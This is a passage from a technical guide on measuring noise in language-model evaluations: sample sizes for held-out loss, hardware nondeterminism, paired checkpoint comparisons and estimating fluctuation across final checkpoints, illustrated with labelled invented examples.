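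They then set a target of at least 1 million tokens per source and 100,000 per domain in each split. A source is a whole collection, such as C4 or a set of Reddit forums, and a few sources had too little text to reach the target. Within each source, they sampled documents from every domain until all domains had the same number of tokens, because uniform sampling would have left the rarer domains with very little text.

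The spread in perplexity seems to shrink with training largely because perplexity itself falls. The paper's appendix gives results for larger samples, with four subsets at each size and the same four random seeds throughout. At 4 million tokens, the perplexity was 42.57 ± 0.29 early in training and 16.14 ± 0.11 near the end. Dividing each spread by its mean gives the approximate spread in loss, which is 0.0068 nats at both checkpoints. At 40 million tokens, the spreads in loss are 0.0021 nats early in training and 0.0019 nats near the end.

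The fall from 0.0068 to 0.0019 nats over a tenfold increase in text is close to the factor of 3.2 that independent sampling predicts, though four subsets are a weak test. Extrapolating to smaller samples gives about 0.04 nats at 100,000 tokens and 0.013 at 1 million. For a trained model with a perplexity of 16, 0.04 nats is about 0.65 points of perplexity. One model's score on web text is therefore accurate to within about 4% at the domain minimum, which is large compared with the differences of around 1% that many data decisions depend on. Comparing two models on the same text requires much less text.

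The authors call the extrapolation "a heuristic simplification". They assumed that their C4 findings would hold for all 585 domains in the benchmark's first version and for other models. They expected the variability to depend also on document length, how mixed the source is and how strong the model is. They left these questions to future benchmarks because changing the evaluation text would have meant removing the new text from the training data and retraining every baseline.

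A team can avoid the assumption by estimating $b$ for each of its own domains and solving for the sample size:

$$n=\frac{b}{(\text{target standard error})^2}.$$

The C4 results imply that reaching a standard error of 0.01 nats takes between 1 and 2 million tokens. The invented legal domain, with $b\approx600$, would take 6 million tokens, or 300 judgments. Using the same minimum number of tokens for both would leave the legal score much noisier than the C4 score.

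The appendix also contains a case where the curve fails. When the authors joined random documents end to end to fill each model input, the spread no longer fell with sample size. Near the end of training, perplexity was 16.55 ± 0.91 on 4 million tokens and 20.07 ± 3.25 on 40 million. They suspect the cause is that joining cuts each document at a place that depends on the documents before it. They also used new random seeds for every entry in this comparison, which gave an unlucky draw more chances to appear. Whatever the cause, a standard error calculated from $b/n$ would have been badly wrong, and the error was visible only because they repeated the evaluation at several sample sizes.

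### A selection made on 36 questions

Small samples are even more misleading when an evaluator uses them to choose the best checkpoint. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a project that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. At first, Verma chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower. The order of some neighbouring checkpoints also changed, but the best version of the training method stayed the same.

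At a true accuracy of about 50%, the 95% margin is ±16 points for 36 questions and ±4.4 points for 500. Each drop was therefore within the margin of the small test. A drop was more likely than a rise because the checkpoint with the highest score tends to be one that was lucky on those questions, and that luck does not carry over to new ones.

Held-out loss has the same problem. The lowest of ten independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below their mean. Suppose the invented team compares ten recipes that are equally good at Greek. On 100 shared windows, the model-specific term gives each score a standard error of $0.04/\sqrt{100}=0.004$ nats, so the winner will look on average about 0.006 nats better than it is. The team can remove this bias by scoring the winner again on text not used to select it.

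Even with a larger sample of 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of the same model in Verma's project produced averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap too wide for sampling error to explain. Verma lists possible causes, including different question files, different code for extracting answers and a different state of the search system, but leaves the absolute score unresolved.

### The same text on another machine

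Wu and colleagues found that scores shifted by up to 0.0045 bits per byte between GPU types. In their tables, they mark a difference between models scored in separate evaluations as beyond noise only if it exceeds twice that shift, or 0.009. For models scored in the same session, the threshold is twice the standard deviation across training seeds.

The choice between these thresholds can change the conclusion. Three runs of one of their 140-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of only 0.0004 bits per byte, so a difference of 0.002 could be clear within one session and undetectable between two. They also used the 0.0045 figure to judge the effect of a training penalty. Removing the penalty changed the loss of their three larger models by at most 0.0016, which they treated as noise, but raised the mean loss of the smallest model by 0.024, well above that figure.

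Other measured effects are much smaller. *SHq* (2026), a paper on storing model weights in fewer bits, scored identical weights of an 8-billion-parameter model on three GPU types. The KL divergence, which here measures how far the compressed model's predictions are from the original's, differed by less than 0.5% between them. For a divergence of 0.1 nats, that would be less than 0.0005 nats. Repeating the compression on another GPU type mattered more, changing 41–42% of the weights. A team that compresses its models before evaluation should therefore do it once and copy the resulting file.

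### Why the arithmetic differs

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number after 1 in bfloat16 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back to 1, and then adding 0.0027 also rounds back to 1. In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

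The same text can get different probabilities on a shared server because the batch size, which depends on how many other requests arrive at that moment, can change the order of summation. With a small batch, the software may split one long sum between several processors to keep them busy, and then add up the parts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the differences mostly don't come from GPU processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same result each time, and a model's whole forward pass also repeats exactly if its inputs and batch do.

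The software also chooses different programs for the same multiplication on different GPU types. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs, using a method that computes in 32-bit precision. None of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs, though the results differed by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. With programs that fix the order of every addition, all seven results matched exactly. These programs cover the model's linear layers, which do most of the computation, but not other parts such as attention.

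In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities of single tokens vary between runs. They ran prompts 50 times in batches with other prompts, using four models and four accelerators. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The scores that the model converts into probabilities varied by about the same amount across the whole range.

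This distinction matters for held-out loss because loss depends on the logarithm of the probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the correct token's score changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$ and its loss by about $-(1-p)\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.02 and $p$ is 0.01, the probability rises by only 0.0002, but the loss falls by 0.02 nats. Loss is therefore most sensitive to score changes on unlikely tokens, and a domain with many of them may have more numerical noise.

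If these errors were independent, they would average out almost completely. One of Wu and colleagues' validation sets has 2,047,000 tokens, so independent errors of 0.02 nats per token would shift its average loss by about 0.00001 nats. A shift of 0.0045 bits per byte is about 0.012 nats per token at four bytes per token, which is roughly a thousand times as large. It probably comes from errors that tend to have the same sign on many tokens, which could happen if one machine used a less exact method. Adding text from the same domain would not reduce such a shift.

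Much of the evidence for large hardware effects comes from generated text, where one changed token alters everything after it. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In a loss evaluation, each next token comes from the text, so a numerical error cannot change the tokens that follow. Even for generated answers, average accuracy can stay nearly constant when many outputs change. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran a small model on two GPUs and found different tokens in about 58% of outputs, but no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

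The effect of batch size is less settled. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with smaller batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found that they varied more with larger ones. Their set-ups differed in the number of GPUs, among other things, so it is safest to keep the batch size fixed.

### Scoring both models in one session

Scoring both models on the same machine, with the same software, precision and batches, gives them nearly the same numerical shift, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) applies this design across several GPUs by running all conditions of each test item on the same GPU.

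Suppose the invented team scored recipe A months ago on an older GPU, with a Greek loss of 2.319 nats, and now scores recipe B on a new one at 2.298, an apparent gain of 0.021. Scoring A again on the new GPU gives 2.310, which reduces the gain to 0.012 and shows that the other 0.009 came from the change of machine. If the team no longer had A's weights, it could score a third checkpoint on both machines and correct A's old loss by the difference, assuming that A would have shifted by the same amount.

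The shifts may not be exactly equal, because rounding depends on the weights and matrix sizes. The team can check by scoring both models on both machines. If B gets 2.306 on the older GPU, the gain there is 0.013 instead of 0.012, so only 0.001 of the machine effect does not cancel. This check is more important for models with different architectures than for two runs of the same architecture.

The record should also include the software version. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared six programs for running language models on a set of school mathematics problems. Each program gave the same accuracy every time, but the highest and lowest accuracies differed by 11 points for one model and 17 for another. Most of the gap came from one program. Without it, the ranges were about 1 and 6 points. These are again scores on generated answers, but they show that an evaluation can be perfectly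 repeatable in one program and still give a different result in another.

Finally, the evaluator should check that the text is identical across runs by comparing the token sequences before comparing the losses. Some chat models insert the current date into their instructions. Cooper and colleagues found that when an evaluation ran past midnight, the change of date could look like hardware noise, with up to 37.6% of prompts diverging between GPUs. In *Dating the Model* (2026), changing only the date made one model's accuracy on a knowledge test vary by 0.78% of its mean, compared with 0.61% for batch size and 0.48% for the GPU model. Plain held-out text has no inserted date, but a changed start marker or a different rule for splitting long documents would cause the same confusion.

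## Comparing two checkpoints on the same windows

Once an evaluator has scored two checkpoints on the same text in one session, each window has two losses. To judge the between-checkpoint shift, which is the change in the domain's average loss, the evaluator needs to know how much the shift varies from window to window. Evaluators often compare the shift with the within-checkpoint spread instead, but a shift that looks negligible by that comparison usually isn't, because most of the spread is difficulty that both checkpoints share. In the invented legal domain, for example, the first checkpoint's windows ranged from 1.89 to 2.11 nats, which makes a shift of 0.010 look negligible.

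### The variance of a difference

Let $A_w$ and $B_w$ be the two checkpoints' losses on window $w$, and let $d_w=B_w-A_w$ be the paired difference. Its variance is the average squared deviation from its mean, which expands into three terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(d)=E\left[\big((B_w-\bar B)-(A_w-\bar A)\big)^2\right]=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance between the two checkpoints' scores is positive when windows that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If the checkpoints were scored on unrelated texts, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would add. Treating scores on shared windows as independent drops this positive covariance and overestimates the error in the difference.

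In the additive model, each loss contains the shared difficulty $D$ and the checkpoint's own departure from it, $I$. If the two checkpoints' departures are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of their losses is $\sigma_D^2$. The variance of the difference is then $2\sigma_I^2$ with pairing and $2(\sigma_D^2+\sigma_I^2)$ without it. Pairing thus multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the checkpoints' window losses. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller gives the reduction as a third in a worked example of this case, but his formula gives a half.) A correlation of 0.99 cuts the variance by 99% and the standard error by 90%.

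To estimate the paired error from $K$ windows, take the standard deviation of the differences and divide by $\sqrt K$:

$$s_d=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{w=1}^{K}(d_w-\bar d)^2},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt K}.$$

Pairing does not make windows from the same document independent, so Miller also gives a clustered version of the paired error.

Banaei and colleagues apply the same idea to single documents. They divide the mean token-by-token difference by $s_d/\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}$, where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of tokens divided by $1+2\sum_k\rho_k$, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between differences $k$ tokens apart. The correction barely raised the probability of ranking an inserted document above an omitted one, from 0.772 to 0.778.

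### The legal windows again

Suppose the invented team scores a second checkpoint on the eight legal windows. Its losses differ from the first checkpoint's by −0.012, −0.008, −0.010, −0.014, −0.006, −0.011, −0.009 and −0.010 nats. The mean difference is −0.010, so the domain's loss falls from 2.000 to 1.990.

The squared deviations of the differences from their mean sum to 0.000042, which gives $s_d=\sqrt{0.000042/7}=0.00245$ and a paired standard error of $0.00245/\sqrt8=0.00087$. The shift is 11.5 standard errors from zero. With the multiplier of 2.36 for eight windows, the 95% interval runs from −0.012 to −0.008.

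If the team had treated the two averages as independent, it would have combined their standard errors of 0.028 and 0.027 into one of 0.039, and the same shift would be only 0.26 standard errors from zero. The results differ so much because the two sets of window losses have a correlation of 0.9996.

The number of windows needed to put a shift $\Delta$ two standard errors from zero is

$$K=\frac{4\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\Delta^2}.$$

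If both checkpoints have the first one's spread of 0.078, the unpaired calculation requires about 489 windows, or 49 million tokens of legal text. The paired calculation requires 0.24 windows, so one window would be enough if the team already knew $s_d$. But the team can't estimate $s_d$ from one window, and an estimate from two would be very poor. With the same mean and spread, the team would need at least three windows for the 95% interval to exclude zero.

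Evaluators should compute the paired error directly from the differences. Miller also gives a formula that computes it from the two separate standard errors and the correlation, which works well for benchmark scores. For losses, the correlation can be so close to 1 that a small rounding error makes the result badly wrong. In the legal example, entering 0.99 instead of 0.9996 gives a standard error of 0.0039, more than four times too large.

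### How closely real losses agree

The invented correlation is high but realistic for closely related weights. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the widely used language-model program llama.cpp, compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that store its weights in different number formats. These comparisons usually use WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, as the test text. The page reports the errors of each model's perplexity and of the paired ratio. The table gives both in nats.

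| Format compared with a 16-bit original | Correlation | Rise in loss | Error if unpaired | Paired error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another 16-bit format | 99.99% | 0.0004 | 0.0086 | 0.00009 |
| About 8 bits per weight | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 0.0086 | 0.00016 |
| About 4 bits | 99.34% | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0.0007 |
| About 2 bits, the crudest shown here | 89.62% | 0.448 | 0.0089 | 0.0029 |

In the first row, pairing makes the standard error about a hundred times smaller, so a change of 0.0004 nats is detectable at 4.7 standard errors. In the last row, where compression has badly damaged the model, pairing still cuts the error to a third. The unpaired error stays nearly constant down the table, but the paired error grows about thirtyfold as the models diverge, so no single paired noise floor for a domain suits every comparison. All these errors are computed from individual tokens and are probably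 too small, because tokens within an article are dependent.

### Wang's decomposition of benchmark noise

Most evidence on paired comparisons comes from benchmarks with right or wrong answers, which have both prediction noise and data noise. Wang calls their sum the total noise. For models $A$ and $B$, question $x$ and random answers, the law of total variance gives

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(A-B)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(E[A-B\mid x]\big)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{E_x\big(\operatorname{Var}[A-B\mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

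The data term is the variance across questions of the models' average difference. The evaluator needs several answers to each question to estimate the prediction term separately.

Wang's all-pairs paired method computes these quantities for every pair of models on a benchmark. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline can mislead, because two models may both differ greatly from the baseline but hardly at all from each other. The analysis draws on millions of question-level results. Wang's online results cover 150 models, or 11,175 possible pairs, on each of two software-engineering benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

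For two models with accuracy near $p$, the total variance of the paired difference on one question was usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single model's score. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the difference is therefore about 2.2 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent would give 3.2 points.

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, it was around twice as large. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the typical standard error from 6 points to 4. Averaging many answers per problem as well reduced it to between 1 and 2. The share of each kind of noise depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise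 at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

The gap is especially wide for closely related models. In training-curve results on SWE-bench Verified, the data part of a single model's standard error was 1.8 points. Two independent scores would have a combined data error of 2.5 points, but the paired data error was only 0.22. The total paired error was still 1.9 points because nearly all of it was prediction noise, which comes from sampling answers. These figures imply that, with prediction noise removed, the models' average scores on each question have a correlation of about 0.99.

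### Which parts apply to loss

A loss evaluation samples no answers, so its prediction term is zero. For multiple-choice tests, Miller recommends scoring the probability of the correct option instead of a sampled answer, which also makes the prediction term zero. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this removes two thirds of the variance of a single model's score.

The paired formula also applies to loss, and so does data noise, which corresponds to the variation in $I$ between windows. The $p(1-p)$ rule does not apply, because it describes right-or-wrong scores. There is also no point in evaluating the same text repeatedly to average away prediction noise. An evaluator can use the all-pairs method on saved window losses, for example to check whether models from one family have smaller paired errors than models from different families. Wang used only right-or-wrong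 benchmarks and did not correct for clustered questions, so the measured sizes of the noise terms should not be applied to loss.

Pairing generally reduces variance more for probabilities than for right-or-wrong scores. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tests image classifiers on original and altered pictures. For digital corruptions, the paired variance was 0.32 times the unpaired variance when the score was correctness, and 0.20 times when it was the probability of the true class. Correctness changes only when a prediction crosses a threshold, so it hides much of the agreement between two models.

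### When pairing helps less

Pairing helps more when the two sets of scores are more strongly correlated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. If the two models' scores have equal variance, pairing then reduces the standard error by 16% to 45%, far less than for two versions of one model. In the image study, pairing reduced the standard error by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images.

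When two models use different tokenizers, windows with the same number of tokens cover different text. Suppose each window has 1,000 tokens, and one tokenizer averages four bytes per token on a domain while the other averages five. The hundredth window then begins at byte 396,000 for one model and byte 495,000 for the other. Subtracting their losses would compare different passages, so the shared difficulty would not cancel. The evaluator should cut the text at the same bytes or document boundaries for both models and compare bits per byte. Even then, one tokenizer may suit Greek words or program code better than the other, which adds real variation to the differences.

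Which text is hard for a model also depends on its training data. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured the median perplexity of 18 models on code in several programming languages. The pattern across languages was more similar between related models than between unrelated ones. If one model's training data contained much more Rust than the other's, the comparison may depend heavily on how many windows contain Rust.

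*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compares the losses of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, on 747 sentences from six books. Across books, the difference in loss correlated strongly with how often each family's training data contained the book (−0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter models). Within books, exposure explained less than 1% of the variance. For a claim about books in general, the sample is therefore closer to six independent units than to 747.

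### Reading the window differences

The average and its standard error do not show how a change is spread across windows. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, small gains on most items can produce the same average as a few large reversals, or as a mix in which each system does better on different items. The following invented examples all have a mean change of −0.010 nats over eight windows.

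| Window differences | Windows that improved | Paired standard error | Mean in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −0.014 and −0.006, as in the legal example | 8 | 0.0009 | 11.5 |
| Seven of 0 and one of −0.080 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| −0.060, 0.040, −0.050, 0.030, −0.070, 0.050, −0.040, 0.020 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.6 |

A single judgment could explain the second row. If the loss on a 20,000-token judgment falls by 0.4 nats per token, the average over a 100,000-token window falls by 0.08. The loss might fall that much because the training data contained a copy of the judgment. A larger gain on that judgment would not make the result clearer, because the mean and the standard error would grow together and their ratio would stay at 1. In the third row, the second checkpoint may be better on tax cases and worse on divorces, and the team could score the two groups as separate domains.

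The simplest check is to plot every difference and read the documents at the extremes. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) plots the differences between two models that predict whether households in Bangladesh would switch to a neighbour's well after learning that their own well contained arsenic. One model's total log score was better by 16.4, with a standard error of 4.4. The plot showed a group of households that the other model predicted particularly badly.

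The team can also recompute the mean with one window left out at a time. In the original legal example, the mean stays between −0.0106 and −0.0094 whichever window is omitted. In the second row of the table, the mean becomes zero without the one large gain. Another check is to count signs, which keeps any extreme value from dominating the result. If each window were equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be 0.8%. Wang shows that this sign test and the bootstrap give nearly the same answer for right-or-wrong scores. For losses they can disagree, because the sign test ignores the size of each difference, and a disagreement suggests that a few windows dominate the mean.

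None of these checks can detect an influential document that is missing from the sample. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, studied the standard error of a similar statistic, the summed difference in log score. They found that the standard error was unreliable when the models made very similar predictions, when the data contained outliers that the models did not account for, and when there were fewer than about 100 observations. Some of these failures arise because cross-validation uses the same data for fitting and testing, which a held-out evaluation avoids. But outliers and small samples remain a problem, since eight windows may miss a rare kind of document.

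### What a small paired error leaves open

A small paired error shows that two sets of weights differ on this kind of text, but not why they differ. In the Llama 3 comparison, changing only the number format, with no further training, produced a difference of 4.7 standard errors. If the team had scored its two checkpoints on different GPU types, the steady drop of about 0.010 nats could also have been a hardware effect, and the paired error would have been just as small.

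We also can't infer a cause in training from the differences alone. In the book comparison, the correlation across books was weaker at 13 billion parameters, at −0.43. Memorization should increase with model size, so this is evidence against the explanation that models memorize books they have seen more often. Six books are also too few to rule out that the two families suit different kinds of writing.

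The team's calculation gives 11.5 standard errors whether the second checkpoint is a later save from the same run, a rerun of recipe A with another seed, or the result of recipe B. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, more of these pairs differed significantly than random sampling of questions would produce, while on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, fewer did.

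Sivula and colleagues distinguish between how well models fitted to one data set predict and how well the same methods would do on average over all possible data sets, and they advise treating the two uncertainties separately. If chance in training caused as much variation in the legal example as in the Greek one, the standard error for a comparison of recipes would be about 0.008 instead of 0.0009, and the shift of −0.010 would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

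*The MultiBERTs* (2021) accounts for variation from both training seeds and test examples by resampling both in a bootstrap. When two models share seeds and examples, the bootstrap uses the same draws for both models, which preserves the pairing. It can't resample seeds when there is only one run per recipe.

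## Using the last checkpoints of a single run

A domain's loss fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next even when the model has almost stopped improving. A paired comparison can show that one model's checkpoint is better than another's, but the order might have been reversed if the team had saved both models a thousand steps earlier. A team with only one run per recipe can estimate this fluctuation from the checkpoints it already has.

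### The standard deviation over the final checkpoints

The standard reference for this estimate is *Signal and Noise*, by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. They score the final $n$ checkpoints of a run, take the standard deviation of the scores and divide it by their mean:

$$\text{relative noise}=\frac{s}{\bar m}.$$

Here $s$ is computed like the spread across windows, but with checkpoints in place of windows, and $\bar m$ is the mean score. Dividing by the mean allows comparisons between benchmarks with different scales. For the loss on one domain, the undivided standard deviation is more useful because it is in nats. Suppose the last ten checkpoints of recipe A have a mean Greek loss of 2.31 nats and a standard deviation of 0.003, so the relative noise is 0.13%. If recipe B has the same standard deviation, this noise gives the difference between their final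 checkpoints a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.003=0.0042$ nats.

In the additive model, this estimates the checkpoint term $C$. The run term $R$ cancels because it is the same for all the checkpoints, and $D$ and $e$ also cancel if the team scores the checkpoints on the same windows in one session. Any part of $I$ that changes between checkpoints remains in the estimate, and it is larger in domains with little text. The recipes differ by 0.012 nats on Greek. That is 2.8 times the wobble of 0.0042, but only 1.2 times the full noise floor of 0.010, which includes run noise.

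This method usually works better with losses than with accuracies. Heineman and colleagues divide the spread between different models' scores by the relative noise to get a signal-to-noise ratio. For 1-billion-parameter models on the mathematics benchmark Minerva MATH, this ratio was 1.9 for exact answers and 88.6 for the bits per byte of the correct solution. In *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, Heineman (2026) lists signal-to-noise analysis among the methods used to develop the evaluations for the open model Olmo 3.

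### Correlation with run noise

The measure needs no extra training, so Heineman and colleagues tested whether it could replace measures that do. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their initial weights, and the other ten only in the order of their data. For each benchmark, they compared the relative noise of the final checkpoints with the spread across initializations ($R^2 = 0.82$), the spread across data orders ($R^2 = 0.86$) and the noise over a whole run ($R^2 = 0.95$).

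These correlations show that benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also tend to have more run noise, which is useful for choosing benchmarks, but they don't show that the two are equal in size. For example, if three benchmarks have checkpoint noise of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and run noise of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.012, then $R^2$ is exactly 1, but a team that used checkpoint noise in place of run noise would underestimate run noise by a factor of three.

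To set a noise floor, the team needs the ratio between the two. The paper plots the individual values but does not give a ratio. The *Signal and Noise* evaluation results are public, so a reader could calculate one. The calculation would need care because the paper measures the spread across runs using scores averaged over 20 checkpoints. Averaging removes most of the variation between checkpoints, which does affect a comparison of single final checkpoints.

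The correlation may also partly reflect differences in benchmark size. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports seed standard deviations of 1.11 points on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, and 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042. Having few questions is likely to make a benchmark noisier between checkpoints too. Domains with equal amounts of text, all scored by loss, differ less in sample size, so the correlation across them could be weaker.

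### How many checkpoints to use

*Signal and Noise* recommends a minimum of nine checkpoints. Its stated criterion is that the estimate $s$ should be within one true standard deviation $\sigma$ of the true value with 95% probability. This means that $s$ must lie between 0 and $2\sigma$. For independent, normally distributed scores, the probability is

$$P\left(\chi^2_{n-1}<4(n-1)\right).$$

Two checkpoints are enough to meet this criterion. With $n=2$, the ratio $s/\sigma$ is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is below 2 with a probability of 95.4%. Nine is the smallest number of checkpoints that keeps the estimated *variance* below twice the true variance with at least 95% probability (95.8%), so the published figure seems to be based on the variance instead.

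The criterion is too loose because it accepts estimates arbitrarily close to zero. With two checkpoints, the estimate is less than half the true value 38% of the time.

Heineman and colleagues also tested a stricter tolerance of 20%, using 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B saved 1,000 steps apart. They treated the standard deviation across all 30 as the true value and repeatedly drew subsets. Estimates from subsets of 20 checkpoints were within 20% of that value more than 95% of the time on most benchmarks.

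This check is too optimistic because each subset contains two thirds of the checkpoints that define the "true" value. If scores were independent and normal, the standard deviation of 20 scores drawn from the 30 would be within 20% of the standard deviation of all 30 about 97% of the time. The standard deviation of 20 new scores would be within 20% of the real value only 78% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 49 independent checkpoints, according to the formula given earlier for the relative error of a standard deviation.

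Plotting the scores can reveal an extreme checkpoint that distorts the noise estimate. In the same test, estimates from five checkpoints met even the loose criterion only 83% of the time for the knowledge benchmark MMLU. A single extreme checkpoint would explain this. A random sample of five of the 30 checkpoints has a 25/30, or 83%, chance of leaving it out. If the sample includes it, the sample's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{30/5}=2.4$ times that of the full set, which is above the limit of 2. MMLU's relative noise was also higher for this model (0.023) than for models with about 1.5 billion (0.010) and 13 billion (0.006) parameters. An evaluator who finds such a checkpoint can score it again to rule out a faulty evaluation.

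If one run has too few checkpoints, several runs can provide a shared estimate of the noise. For some of their experiments, Heineman and colleagues averaged the noise of the last five checkpoints over 25 models. Pooling variances in this way gives 100 degrees of freedom and a relative error of about 7% in the estimated standard deviation, provided the scores are independent and have the same variance in every run. Pooling also avoids using much earlier checkpoints from any run.

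### Removing the trend

Going further back is a problem because the model may still be improving, and the standard deviation counts this improvement as noise. Suppose, in the invented example, that the code loss falls by 0.001 nats from each checkpoint to the next, with an independent wobble of 0.001 around this line. If the slope is $\beta$ per checkpoint, the expected value of the ordinary variance is

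$$E(s^2)=\sigma^2+\beta^2\,\frac{n(n+1)}{12}.$$

For ten checkpoints, this is $0.001^2\times(1+9.17)$, and its square root is 0.0032 nats. The estimate is therefore more than three times the true wobble, and most of it comes from steady progress.

A simple remedy is to use the changes between neighbouring checkpoints:

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2=\frac{1}{2(n-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(L_{t+1}-L_t)^2.$$

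The denominator includes a 2 because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one. A linear trend adds only $\beta^2/2$ to the expected result, however many checkpoints the team uses. Here the estimate is $0.001\times\sqrt{1.5}=0.0012$ nats.

| Checkpoints used | Ordinary standard deviation | From successive differences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.0012 |
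| 20 | 0.0060 | 0.0012 |
| 30 | 0.0089 | 0.0012 |

All rows describe the same invented run, with a true wobble of 0.001. Using more checkpoints makes the ordinary estimate worse, so advice to use 20 or 30 is safe only if the trend across them is negligible. With ten checkpoints, the ordinary estimate is less than 10% too high only if the slope per checkpoint is below about 15% of the wobble.

Subtracting the average change from every difference removes a linear trend. Fitting a straight line and taking the standard deviation of the residuals, with $n-2$ in the denominator, does the same. Neither method fully removes a curved trend.

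*Signal and Noise* measures noise over the whole run by averaging the absolute changes between checkpoints. When calculating this measure, it subtracts overall improvement, but it doesn't do so for the measure based on the final checkpoints. Subtracting the trend matters more for losses than for accuracies, because loss curves are usually smoother, so the trend accounts for more of the standard deviation.

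### Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints

Successive differences also have a weakness, because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one, so a run that does badly by chance at one checkpoint will often still do badly at the next. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes the random fluctuations along a training run as strongly correlated in time.

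If there is no trend and neighbouring checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the expected value of $\hat\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2$ is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The ordinary variance is also too small, but usually by less. Its expected value is $\sigma^2(1-\bar\rho)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs of checkpoints. The table below assumes ten checkpoints, no trend and a correlation that shrinks by the same factor with each extra step between two checkpoints.

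| Correlation between neighbours | Ordinary estimate as a share of $\sigma$ | Successive-difference estimate as a share of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

When checkpoint scores are strongly correlated, correcting for the trend misses two thirds of the fluctuation. Trend and correlation bias the estimate in opposite directions, so an estimate can look plausible because the two errors cancel.

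The team can look for both by repeating the calculation with checkpoints two, three or more places apart. At a distance of $k$, half the mean squared difference has an expected value of

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho_k)+\frac{k^2\beta^2}{2}.$$

If the values rise with $k$ and then level off, the plateau estimates $\sigma^2$. If they keep rising faster and faster, a trend is probably responsible, and the team should remove it first. A short series gives only a rough curve, because few pairs of checkpoints are far apart.

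The report has to state the checkpoint spacing for the same reason. The OLMo 2 checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, while Heineman also shows a 1-billion-parameter run evaluated every 10 steps. Twenty checkpoints at the shorter spacing cover only 190 steps, so their standard deviation can miss slower fluctuations.

### Learning-rate decay

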